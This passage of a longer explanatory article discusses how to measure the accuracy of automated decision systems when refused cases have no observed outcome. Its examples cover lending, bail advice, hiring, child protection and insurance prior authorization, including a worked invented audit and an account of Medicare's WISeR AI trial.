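
Reweighting hardly helped, and combining it with predictions gave worse results. The method in the last row gives each refused applicant a random outcome, with the odds set by an existing risk score, and averages the results over many repetitions. It did well here, but Monedo's approval process was fully automated, so few unrecorded facts can have influenced it. In simulations where staff overruled the scorecard, the method was less accurate, though still more accurate than using approved loans only.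 The random loans were needed to find out which methods in the table were accurate.

Such samples are rare. Kozodoi and several of the same colleagues explain in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) that they are very costly, because the lender has to lend to high-risk applicants it would normally turn down. The cost can be roughly estimated from the loan terms Kozodoi and colleagues assume in their profit calculations: a $375 loan, 17.33% interest and recovery of half the debt from bad borrowers. On these terms, a good loan earns $65 and a bad one loses $155. The random loans went bad 27 percentage points more often than ordinary ones, so each cost about $59 more on average, or $117,000 for all 1,967.

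These terms come from the US market, so Monedo's actual cost may have been quite different. Using the same terms, Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that a lender who set its approval rate with the better evaluation method would gain about $29 per loan. That gain would cover the cost of the experiment after about 4,000 loans.

### How many approvals, and which ones

An evaluator who only wants a failure rate needs far fewer loans than Monedo made. If the true rate is around 20% and the evaluator wants a 95% margin of error of 5 points, the number of random approvals is

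n = 1.96² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.05² ≈ 246

About 49 of these 246 approvals would fail. An evaluator who wants separate figures for two groups needs 246 approvals in each.

The evaluator can avoid some of the failures by limiting which cases enter the lottery. In the earlier loan example, only the 100 applicants whom the officers refused and the AI would approve affected the comparison between the two. The lottery need not include the 300 whom both would refuse, unless the evaluator suspects that the AI has copied a mistake from the officers.

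The chance of random approval doesn't have to be the same for every applicant. Suppose a bank would normally refuse 1,000 borderline applicants and 1,000 much riskier ones. It approves a random one in five of the first group, and 40 of those 200 loans fail. It approves a random one in fifty of the second group, and 10 of those 20 loans fail. Each borderline loan then represents 5 applicants and each riskier loan represents 50, so the estimated failure rate is (40 × 5 + 10 × 50) / 2,000, or 35%. The bank makes only 220 of these loans, but the margin of error is about 11 points because 20 loans represent half of the applicants.

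This is the same reweighting that worked poorly on Monedo's ordinary loans. It is sound here because the bank set the chances itself and doesn't have to guess them. The method still assumes the bank treats test loans like any others. If staff know which loans are tests and phone those borrowers before each payment, the measured failure rate will be too low. The result also goes out of date as the economy and the applicants change.

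Tax agencies have a similar problem because they mostly audit returns that look suspicious, so they learn little about the rest. The US Internal Revenue Service therefore also audits a random sample of returns for research. Random audits are easier to justify than random loans because an honest taxpayer loses only time and perhaps an accountant's fee. The main bias in these audits is that auditors miss well-hidden income, so the measured rate of cheating is too low. An AI trained on the audits would learn to find the kinds of cheating that auditors already find.

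### Showing the AI's advice in half of the cases

A court can randomly choose the cases in which a judge sees an AI's advice, which is easier than releasing defendants at random. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that rates defendants on their age and nine facts about their criminal history. It gives separate scores for the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a second formula turns these scores into a recommendation. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return or demand cash bail.

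Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from this trial:

| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases** | 943 | 948 |
| **Judge and formula agree** | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| **Only the formula wants cash bail** | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| **Only the judge wants cash bail** | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the advice raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain. But the judges' decisions did not become significantly more accurate on any of the three risks, so an evaluator who relied on the agreement rate would have reported progress that the accuracy results did not support.

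The accuracy comparison counts it as a mistake to release someone who then causes trouble, or to demand bail from someone who would have caused none. Nobody observes the second kind of mistake directly, but random assignment reveals the *difference* between the two groups, as in the trial of loan officers that D'Amour described.

The trial provides less evidence about how well the formula would decide alone. In the 943 cases where the judge didn't see the advice, the formula recommended cash bail for 195 people whom the judge released, and their behaviour is on record. It recommended release without cash bail for 89 others for whom the judge required it, and nobody knows how they would have behaved without it. Even if the formula was right about all 89, the judge made fewer mistakes as long as fewer than 53 of the 195 caused trouble, if both kinds of mistake count equally.

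This helps explain why the results differ by type of risk. Only 5% of all defendants in the trial were arrested for a new violent crime, so the 195 very probably included fewer than 53 such people. Ben-Michael and colleagues used both halves of the trial and the defendants' records to get tighter bounds, and found that the formula alone would make more mistakes than the judges about violent crime. Missed court dates were more common, at 18%, and the evidence there favours the judges only if one considers a needless demand for bail at least 1.63 times as bad as a release that leads to a missed date.

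An evaluator can reuse this trial to test newer AIs by running them on the old files. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, and found that it also recommended needless bail more often than the judges did. Current models may do better. For any AI, the remaining uncertainty comes from the people it would release but the judge didn't.

The trial's 1,891 cases are interim data, about 40% of those enrolled. If judges applied what they learned from the scores to cases without scores, the two groups would become more alike and the trial would understate the effect of the advice. The researchers used only first arrests partly to reduce this problem. They also count cash bail as correct for anyone who would have caused trouble without it, even if the bail didn't prevent it. That favours harsh decisions, so it can't explain why the harsher formula did worse.

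### Exploring where the model knows least

Random approval gives familiar and unfamiliar kinds of applicants the same chance, although the evaluator has more to learn from the unfamiliar ones. An *exploring* algorithm approves some cases because its predictions about them are uncertain. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) applied this idea to the hiring of analysts and consultants at a large US company. The company's recruiters reject 95% of applicants after reading their applications, and nine out of ten interviews don't lead to a hire.

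The researchers trained a standard model to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. The exploring model adds a bonus to that prediction:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose education, work history and other characteristics are unusual in the model's training data. Suppose two applicants both have a predicted chance of 10%. One resembles hundreds of earlier interviewees and gets a bonus of 2 points, while the other resembles only a handful and gets 15. The exploring model selects the second for an interview. As the company interviews more people of that kind, their bonus shrinks, and if it hires few of them, the model stops selecting them.

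The two models chose very different people:

| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of interviews going to Black or Hispanic applicants** | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| **Share of interviewees the company would hire** | 10% | 32% | 27% |

On these figures, the company could interview more than twice as many Black and Hispanic applicants and still hire a much larger share of the people it interviews. The standard model would lead to a slightly higher share being hired, but it would cut the already small number of Black and Hispanic applicants interviewed by more than half.

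However, many of the people the exploring model chose were never interviewed. The study replays old applications, so a model could learn from a choice only when a recruiter had chosen the same person. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that selects 50 theatre majors when recruiters interviewed only five. In the test period, recruiters interviewed about 214 Black or Hispanic applicants, and the exploring model would have chosen about 553, so at least 339 of its choices have no outcome.

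The 32% and 27% therefore come from reweighting the applicants whom recruiters interviewed. They are too high if recruiters rejected applicants for good reasons that aren't in the data. That is less likely than usual at this company, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly the same standardised information as the researchers. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones. If the strict recruiters had known something useful, the applicants they chose should have done better.

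Another weakness is that the outcome, being hired, is partly a human label, since it means that the company's interviewers wanted the person and the person accepted. If the interviewers undervalue a certain kind of applicant, both models will learn to do the same. Li and colleagues have performance ratings and promotions for only a small number of the people hired. These data are weak evidence that the people the models choose do at least as well in the job as those the recruiters choose.

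A company that used the exploring model in practice would observe the missing outcomes. These would be good for training but would not be representative of the refused applicants, because the model never selects people it confidently rates as poor. If some of those confident ratings are wrong, the company would find out only by interviewing applicants at random.

Exploration also has to slow down or end eventually. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) works out when a lender should stop exploring, in the simplified case where all applicants look the same. Suppose the lender breaks even if 80% of borrowers repay. If two of its first three borrowers have repaid, it should generally keep lending, because the true repayment rate could easily be above 80% and finding that out would be valuable for years. If 67 of 100 have repaid, it should stop. The best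 policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as evidence accumulates.

A lender that follows this policy may stop lending to a group after a run of bad luck and never discover its mistake, since it makes no more loans to that group. Stopping can still be the most profitable choice if the lender values present profits more than later ones. Wei shows that if distant profits count as much as present ones, the best policy never stops approvals entirely. A regulator concerned about groups that lenders no longer approve might therefore want test approvals to continue long after lenders would stop them.

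### Outcomes in other organisations' records

An evaluator can sometimes find out what happened to refused people without approving any of them. An applicant refused by one bank may get a similar loan elsewhere, and the repayments then appear on the applicant's credit report. Suppose a bank refuses 100 applicants, 60 of them borrow from another lender, and 9 of those 60 default. The default rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 9%, if the other 40 would all have repaid, to 49%, if they would all have defaulted.

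An evaluator who applies the 15% default rate of the 60 to all 100 assumes that the 40 who found no loan are equally risky. They are probably riskier, since other lenders may have refused them too, so 15% is probably too low. A difference in loan terms can instead make the estimate too high. If the second lender charged much more interest, some of the 9 who defaulted might have repaid the cheaper loan that the first bank refused them.

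Hospital records serve a similar purpose in child protection. The Allegheny County hotline tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, but removal is itself a decision by the authorities and seldom happens without an investigation. A hospital treats an injured child whether or not the county has opened a case, so an error by the hotline workers doesn't automatically become an error in the outcome. Researchers have compared the tool's scores with later hospital visits and found that children with high scores had more injuries.

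Injuries are a poor measure of some of the harm that hotline workers care about, though. A neglected child may never need a hospital. A child whose family moves away or uses a hospital not covered by the data will seem unharmed, much as the datasets studied by Chang and Wiens count untested patients as healthy. Investigations that prevent injuries to high-risk children also make the tool look less accurate than it is. But ordinary accidents are more common in some neighbourhoods than others, so a tool that mostly detects poverty could predict injuries fairly well even if it can't detect abuse.

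An insurer could use hospital claims or a disease registry to find patients who received a serious diagnosis within a year of being refused a scan. Some patients also pay for refused care themselves, as Gene Lokken's family did. But people who can afford a private scan, or who worry enough to buy one, may differ in health from those who go without.

### Denials reversed on appeal

When an insurer reverses a denial, the patient usually gets the treatment, and an evaluator can track the outcome. This resembles a test approval, except that the sample depends on which patients appeal and which denials the reviewers reverse.

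Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 scans, and patients appeal and win at the 2024 Medicare Advantage rates. The insurer then approves about 93 of the scans. If 30 of those reveal a serious illness, the rate among the approved scans is 32%. But among all 1,000 patients, the share with a serious illness that a scan would reveal could be from 3% to 94%.

The 32% is probably too high for the patients who didn't appeal, because a worried doctor is more likely to help with an appeal. Delay can bias the figure in either direction. Some patients get worse while they wait, so a scan finds more than it would have found at first. Others die or go to an emergency department before the insurer decides, and drop out of the sample. These cases add little for an evaluator who already has outcomes from a random sample. They are mainly useful for finding examples of serious illness that an AI would have missed,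 which the evaluator can do by running the AI on the original files.

### Who bears the harm of a test approval

The same lottery can be reasonable in one field and indefensible in another, because the harm of a failed approval falls on different people.

When a test loan fails, the bank loses money it chose to risk, but the borrower is also worse off. Wei lists damage to creditworthiness among the consequences of a failed loan, and someone who falls behind may also face fees and debt collectors. About 1,300 of the people Monedo approved at random fell at least three months behind, and many of them would normally have been refused. They had asked for the loans, but they presumably didn't know that the lender had skipped its usual check.

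The bank could promise not to pursue test borrowers who default. That would be kinder, but some borrowers who knew about the promise would stop paying because of it, and the experiment would no longer measure how people treat an ordinary loan. A bank can avoid this problem by making test loans small, or by forgiving the debt afterwards without announcing it in advance.

If a court releases a dangerous defendant as a test, the harm may fall on a stranger who never agreed to take part and gains nothing from the release. A sample of 246 releases with a 20% failure rate would mean about 49 failures. A court might accept that many missed court dates, but if the failures were violent crimes, no judge could reasonably order the releases to get a better estimate. Detention also wrongs people, since most of those 246 would be in jail even though they weren't going to do anything wrong. That is a reason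 to release people whom the evidence suggests are safe, but a lottery would release people regardless of that evidence.

Approving a treatment is different because the patient who takes the medical risk also stands to benefit. The patient's own doctor has recommended it, and the patient can still decline. The insurer pays most of the cost, which its other members share through their premiums. If the insurer randomly approves 246 scans it would normally refuse and 49 turn out to fall outside the policy, it has paid for 49 scans too many.

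This argument doesn't cover every treatment. An insurer may refuse an operation or a high dose of opioids because it would probably hurt the patient, and an evaluator should leave such requests out of the lottery. A scan can also cause harm by leading to a needless biopsy. Where supply is limited, as with beds in a good rehabilitation clinic, a patient approved through the lottery may take a bed from someone who needed it more.

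It would be wrong for an insurer to run the reverse experiment, refusing treatment to randomly chosen patients who qualify for it to see how they get on, even if they all recovered. The insurer would be breaking its contract with people who may be too ill to object. In child protection, ignoring a random share of worrying calls puts children at risk, and investigating a random share of the others sends officials into the homes of families who have probably done nothing wrong. An evaluator there might start by investigating a few more of the calls on which workers disagree.

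### Why recovery does not settle entitlement

Suppose an insurer stops paying for an old man's nursing care a week early. His daughter takes unpaid leave, helps him wash and walk, and he recovers fully. If his policy covered that week, the denial was wrongful despite his recovery, because the insurer owed him the care his daughter provided.

An evaluator who used outcomes as the reference standard would miss many such cases. Take 100 refused patients, with invented numbers:

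| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Entitled to the care** | 50 | 10 |
| **Not entitled** | 36 | 4 |

Under the policy, 60 of these refusals were mistakes. Judging them by whether the patient recovered gives only 14, which leaves out 50 of the 60 wrongful refusals. It also includes 4 correct refusals, because some patients do badly for reasons that the refused care would not have changed.

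Approving some requests at random as a test doesn't remove this difficulty. If an insurer approves a scan this way and it shows nothing, the patient may still have been entitled to it, because scans are often done to rule something out. An AI trained on such results would learn to refuse scans that are likely to come back clear, even when the policy covers them.

Random approvals can show whether a treatment helps if the evaluator compares the patients approved by the lottery with those refused by it. If the approved patients do no better, the insurer has a reason to change its policy for next year. Until the policy changes, patients who meet the current criteria are still entitled to the treatment.

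Outcomes can reveal wrongful denials only when the policy itself is about risk. Under the earlier hypothetical rule, an insurer pays for imaging when a patient's risk is at least 2%. Suppose it refuses 1,000 requests, and 40 of those patients die or have a cardiac arrest within 30 days. If all 1,000 had been below the threshold, the insurer should have expected fewer than 20. Some of the refused patients were therefore almost certainly entitled to the scan, and the evaluator can learn this without approving anyone. But the count doesn't identify them, because the 40 may include patients whose risk was below 2%, and many of the wrongly refused patients will be among the 960 who had neither outcome.

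## An audit of an insurance approval system, worked through

Suppose an insurer wants an AI to decide its prior authorization requests. It tests the AI on 100,000 old requests that its own reviewers decided without AI help, and the AI matches their decisions in 95% of cases, with a respectable kappa of 0.64. (All numbers in this audit are invented.) The insurer hires an outside auditor to find out how many of the AI's decisions are correct under the rules.

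### Choosing which files to re-review

The auditor has physicians from other institutions decide a random sample of 2,000 files afresh. Two physicians read each file separately, without seeing what the AI or the insurer decided. At half an hour a reading, this takes 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. (To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that they settle every file. Real reviewers would find some of them indeterminate.)

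A plain random sample of 2,000 would include only about 20 of the 1,000 requests that the AI denied and the insurer had approved. The auditor therefore divides the requests into four groups and samples them at different rates:

| | Requests | Files re-reviewed | Weight of each file | AI wrong in the sample | Estimated AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both approve** | 90,000 | 900 | 100 | 18 | 1,800 wrongful approvals |
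| **Both deny** | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 wrongful denials |
| **Only the AI denies** | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 100 | 500 wrongful denials |
| **Only the insurer denied** | 4,000 | 400 | 10 | 240 | 2,400 wrongful approvals |

A file's weight is the number of requests it stands for, which is the size of its group divided by the number of files re-reviewed in that group. The auditor multiplies the number of errors in each sample by that sample's weight and adds up the results. The AI wrongly denied about 1,500 requests, a quarter of its 6,000 denials. It wrongly approved about 4,200, or 4.5% of its 94,000 approvals. Overall, it was right in 94.3% of cases.

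The 95% agreement rate was therefore close to the AI's accuracy, because the AI happened to repeat slightly more than half of the insurer's errors. But the agreement rate was a poor guide to wrongful denials. Judged against the insurer's decisions, 1,000 of the AI's 6,000 denials (17%) looked wrongful. The physicians upheld half of those 1,000 denials, and they found another 1,000 wrongful denials where the AI and the insurer had agreed.

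### How precise the estimates are

The margin of error for a total built from several groups is

margin = 1.96 × √(sum over the groups of N² × p × (1 − p) / n)

where N is the number of requests in a group, n is the number of files re-reviewed, and p is the share of those in which the AI was wrong. For the wrongful denials, the two groups contribute 8,000 and 1,250 to the sum. The square root of 9,250 is about 96, so the margin is about 190. The AI's wrongful denials number between roughly 1,310 and 1,690, or 22% to 28% of its denials.

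The estimate of wrongful approvals is much less precise, at 4,200 plus or minus 850. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 18 errors found among the requests that both approved, since each one represents 100 requests. Reviewing 2,700 more files from that group would roughly halve the margin, but an auditor who cares mainly about patients may reasonably decide not to.

### What the appeals add

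Patients choose which denials to appeal, so the auditor keeps appeal results out of these estimates but can still use them as a check. Suppose patients appealed 500 of the 5,000 denials that the AI would repeat, and the insurer reversed 400. In 160 of those reversals, the appeal supplied a missing document, so the other 240 denials were wrong based on the original file.

The physicians' estimate for this group, 1,000, is well above 240, as it should be. If they had found only 150 of these denials wrongful (3%), they would have missed mistakes that the insurer had already conceded.

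The 240 files also show what kinds of mistake to look for. In many of them, the insurer refused an MRI because the patient hadn't completed six weeks of treatment, which its policy doesn't require. The auditor goes back to the random sample and finds 40 shared denials in which the patient met every condition in the policy and the insurer refused for this reason alone. The physicians had called 30 of these denials wrongful and 10 correct. In those 10 cases, they may have assumed the six-week condition applied because they had seen it so often at other insurers.

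### If the physicians share the insurer's bias

The physicians missed 10 out of 40, so they may miss other wrongful denials too. The auditor can't tell how many, so it makes sense to recalculate the results under several assumptions about that number.

Suppose the physicians recognise only 75% of the entitled patients whom the insurer refused. They found 1,000 wrongful denials among the requests that both the insurer and the AI denied, so the real number would be 1,000 / 0.75, or about 1,330. The same correction raises the number of entitled patients among the 4,000 requests that only the insurer denied from 1,600 to about 2,130, so some of the AI's apparent wrongful approvals would be correct. The 500 wrongful denials that the AI made alone need no correction, because the insurer had approved those requests.

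| Wrongful insurer denials that the physicians miss | AI's wrongful denials | AI's wrongful approvals | AI's accuracy | Insurer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1,500 (25% of its denials) | 4,200 | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| **25%** | 1,830 (31%) | 3,670 | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| **50%** | 2,500 (42%) | 2,600 | 94.9% | 92.5% |

The AI's accuracy barely changes, because the increase in wrongful denials nearly offsets the decrease in wrongful approvals. The share of its denials that are wrongful changes by far more than the 3-point margin of error. In the audit's uncorrected results, the insurer's reviewers are slightly more accurate than the AI, but if the physicians missed more than 20% of the insurer's wrongful denials, the AI is more accurate.

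If the physicians miss the same share in both groups, they can't be missing more than 60%. Above that, the 4,000 requests that only the insurer denied would have to include more than 4,000 entitled patients. At 60%, half of the AI's denials would be wrongful.

They could also lean toward approval, since doctors who order these treatments may read a policy generously. If a fifth of the denials they called wrongful were correct, the share of the AI's denials that were wrongful would fall from 25% to 20%.

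With all this in hand, the auditor can sort the claims that the insurer might like to make:

| Claim | Does the audit support it? |
|---|---|
| **The AI matches past decisions in 95% of cases** | Yes, by counting |
| **The AI is right in about 94% of cases** | Yes, at every level of bias in the table above |
| **At least a fifth of the AI's denials are wrongful** | Yes, unless the physicians lean towards patients |
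| **The AI wrongly denies fewer patients than the insurer did** | Yes, by about 1,100, and by more if the physicians share the insurer's bias |
| **The AI is more accurate than the insurer's reviewers** | No, the answer depends on the physicians' bias |
| **The AI treats different groups of patients equally** | No, a group making a tenth of the requests has only about 50 files among the shared denials, a margin of 11 points |

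### How Medicare pays for denials in its AI trial

WISeR, the trial of AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare, began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. In each state, one private company reviews the requests.

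The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays these companies nothing for an approval. For a denial that stands, the formula in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) is

payment = average Medicare spending × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount removes savings that Medicare's existing contractors would probably have made anyway. The multiplier is 100% for a quality score of 85 or more, 95% for a score of 60 to 84, and 90% for anything lower. If Medicare spends an average of $8,000 on a procedure and the discount is 3%, a company with a top score gets $1,940 for each denial, and one with the worst possible score gets $1,746.

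That penalty is small. A company whose wrongful denials raise its number of standing denials by more than about 11% comes out ahead even at the lowest score, before counting the cost of handling requests. CMS can impose stronger sanctions by withholding payment or removing a company from the trial, but only if it notices the problem and decides to act.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* defends the design. A company gets only one payment per patient and service, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it bears the cost of handling every resubmission. It loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. These rules make it unprofitable to deny a request that the doctor will pursue, but they do little for a patient whose doctor gives up.

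Doctors also have a financial interest, because they earn more when they perform more procedures. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* cites providers who bill Medicare for expensive skin substitutes and nerve stimulators that may not help the patient. Needless surgery harms patients, and an audit that counted only wrongful denials would miss that harm.

### Who judges whether a WISeR denial was right

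WISeR has several checks on denials, with different people deciding what is correct:

| Check | What counts as right | Who chooses the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician review before each denial** | The clinician's reading of Medicare's coverage rules | The company |
| **Resubmission, with a call between doctors if requested** | The company's new decision | The company |
| **Audit of decisions** | The auditors' reading of the same rules | CMS |
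| **Appeal of a denied bill** | The appeal decision | Medicare's existing appeals system |

The CMS audit comes closest to the invented audit because it compares decisions with the coverage rules rather than with past decisions. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lists the audit as one of several quality measures, alongside processing times and the results of resubmissions and appeals. CMS also promises an independent, federally funded evaluation. The RFA doesn't specify whether the auditors work from a random sample, re-review approvals, or see the company's decision before they judge a file.

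Appeals are an even weaker check here than in private insurance. Under CMS's rules, doctors can resubmit a denied request as often as they like, but no one can file a formal appeal until Medicare has denied a bill. Someone must first perform the procedure, knowing that Medicare will refuse to pay for it, so patients who go without the procedure never appear in the appeal data.

The exemption scheme uses the company's own decisions as the reference standard for whether a doctor follows the rules. Doctors who submit at least 10 requests can skip further reviews if the company approves at least 90% of them. If a doctor submits 10 sound requests and the company wrongly denies two, the doctor's approval rate is 80%, so the reviews continue and the company could earn from further denials.

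According to PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?*, an audit found that the regular contractors who run Medicare's older prior authorization programme reviewed requests with 99% accuracy. They approved just under 75% of 207,000 requests in fiscal year 2023. Even if every error was a wrongful denial, only about 4% of the denials would have been wrong, far lower than the invented AI's 25%. Medicare pays the contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they have no share in the savings. However, the 99% figure is reliable only if the auditors read the rules correctly.

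### What the released records show

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the trial and published about 1,000 pages of them in September. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of the two, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days.

Only a re-review of a random sample would show how many of the 20,000 denials were wrongful. The denial rate alone doesn't show this, because CMS picked these services believing that doctors overuse them, and a company may also deny a request whose paperwork is incomplete. Virtix's rate is about twice that of Medicare's regular contractors, but they review different services.

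The records also show that Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. If it did, a developer who used Ohio's early approvals as labels would be training an AI on decisions that no person or program had checked.

EFF released a second batch of records in October. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) argues that they show the need for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government. The batch includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS told Virtix it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance. CMS also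 told New Jersey's contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes.

The letters show that CMS was watching, and in Innovaccer's case it threatened to withhold payment. As Hanson points out, they don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. The evidence of delay is firmer. An April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks.

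The records also don't show whether the companies' systems make the same errors as private insurers. CMS looked for companies that had handled prior authorization for other payers, including Medicare Advantage plans. A system that learned from those plans' denials could carry their practices, such as the six-week condition for MRIs, into traditional Medicare. EFF writes that little is known about the training data.

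### Fewer procedures, for better or worse

The best evidence on WISeR's effects comes from data on how many procedures doctors performed. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study that Neprash and Barnett published in *JAMA* in October. Over the first six months, use of epidural steroid injections in the six states fell by about 15% relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, so prior authorization probably caused the drop. The effect weakened in the second quarter.

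This comparison needs no human labels, but it also has no standard for which procedures should have gone ahead. A 20% drop could consist mostly of useless operations or mostly of needed ones that were wrongly denied, and Neprash and Barnett couldn't determine whether the missing procedures would have been wasteful. Re-reviewing denied requests would answer part of that question, but it would miss patients whose doctors stopped submitting requests, because they would have no file to review.

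Congressional Democrats pressed CMS for more data on the trial in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). Patients and doctors quoted in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) called the trial "horrendous", while federal officials maintained that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs. Congress may end the trial before anyone measures its error rate. In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding the trial. That bill stalled, but the temporary law that now funds the government expires on December 11.

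### The state regulators' questionnaire

State insurance regulators are piloting the AI Systems Evaluation Tool in 2026 through their national association, the NAIC. The tool is a set of forms on which an insurer describes how widely it uses AI, how it governs that use, how its high-risk systems work and what data they rely on. The forms give examiners a consistent way to find the systems that deserve a closer look.

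To assess accuracy, however, a questionnaire relies on the insurer's own tests, so the insurer chooses the reference standard and the reviewers. The insurer in the worked audit could truthfully report that it had tested its AI on 100,000 real requests and that 95% of the AI's decisions were correct when checked against those of trained reviewers. An examiner would learn much more by asking who decided the right answers, whether they had seen the original decisions, and what share of the denials they found wrongful. If the insurer can't answer the last question, the examiner could request a random sample of denied files and have independent physicians read them.

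### What a human reviewer can catch

Many rules are meant to prevent wrongful denials by requiring a human to make or confirm each denial. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. Medicare Advantage has a similar requirement, and CMS requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every denial in WISeR. Under all of these rules, the insurer or its contractor normally selects and pays the reviewer.

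Suppose the insurer applies such a rule in the worked audit and sends the AI's 6,000 denials to its own reviewers, who decide each request as they did before. They reverse the 1,000 denials that only the AI made, half of them correctly, and confirm the other 5,000. Wrongful denials fall from 1,500 to 1,000, which benefits 500 patients, but a fifth of the remaining denials are still wrongful, and a clinician has now confirmed each of them. The reviewers also turn 500 correct denials into wrongful approvals.

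The benefit shrinks if the reviewers see the AI's recommendation and defer to it, a concern EFF raises about WISeR. If reviewers defer in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, they rescue only 250 patients. A record that a clinician confirmed 92% of the AI's denials would be consistent with this deference, but also with an AI that was nearly always right.

Independent physicians who decided without seeing the AI's answer would reverse about 1,500 of the 6,000 denials if they judged as the audit's physicians did. The insurer would have to pay them to read three times as many files as the audit required, and patients would wait longer for a decision.
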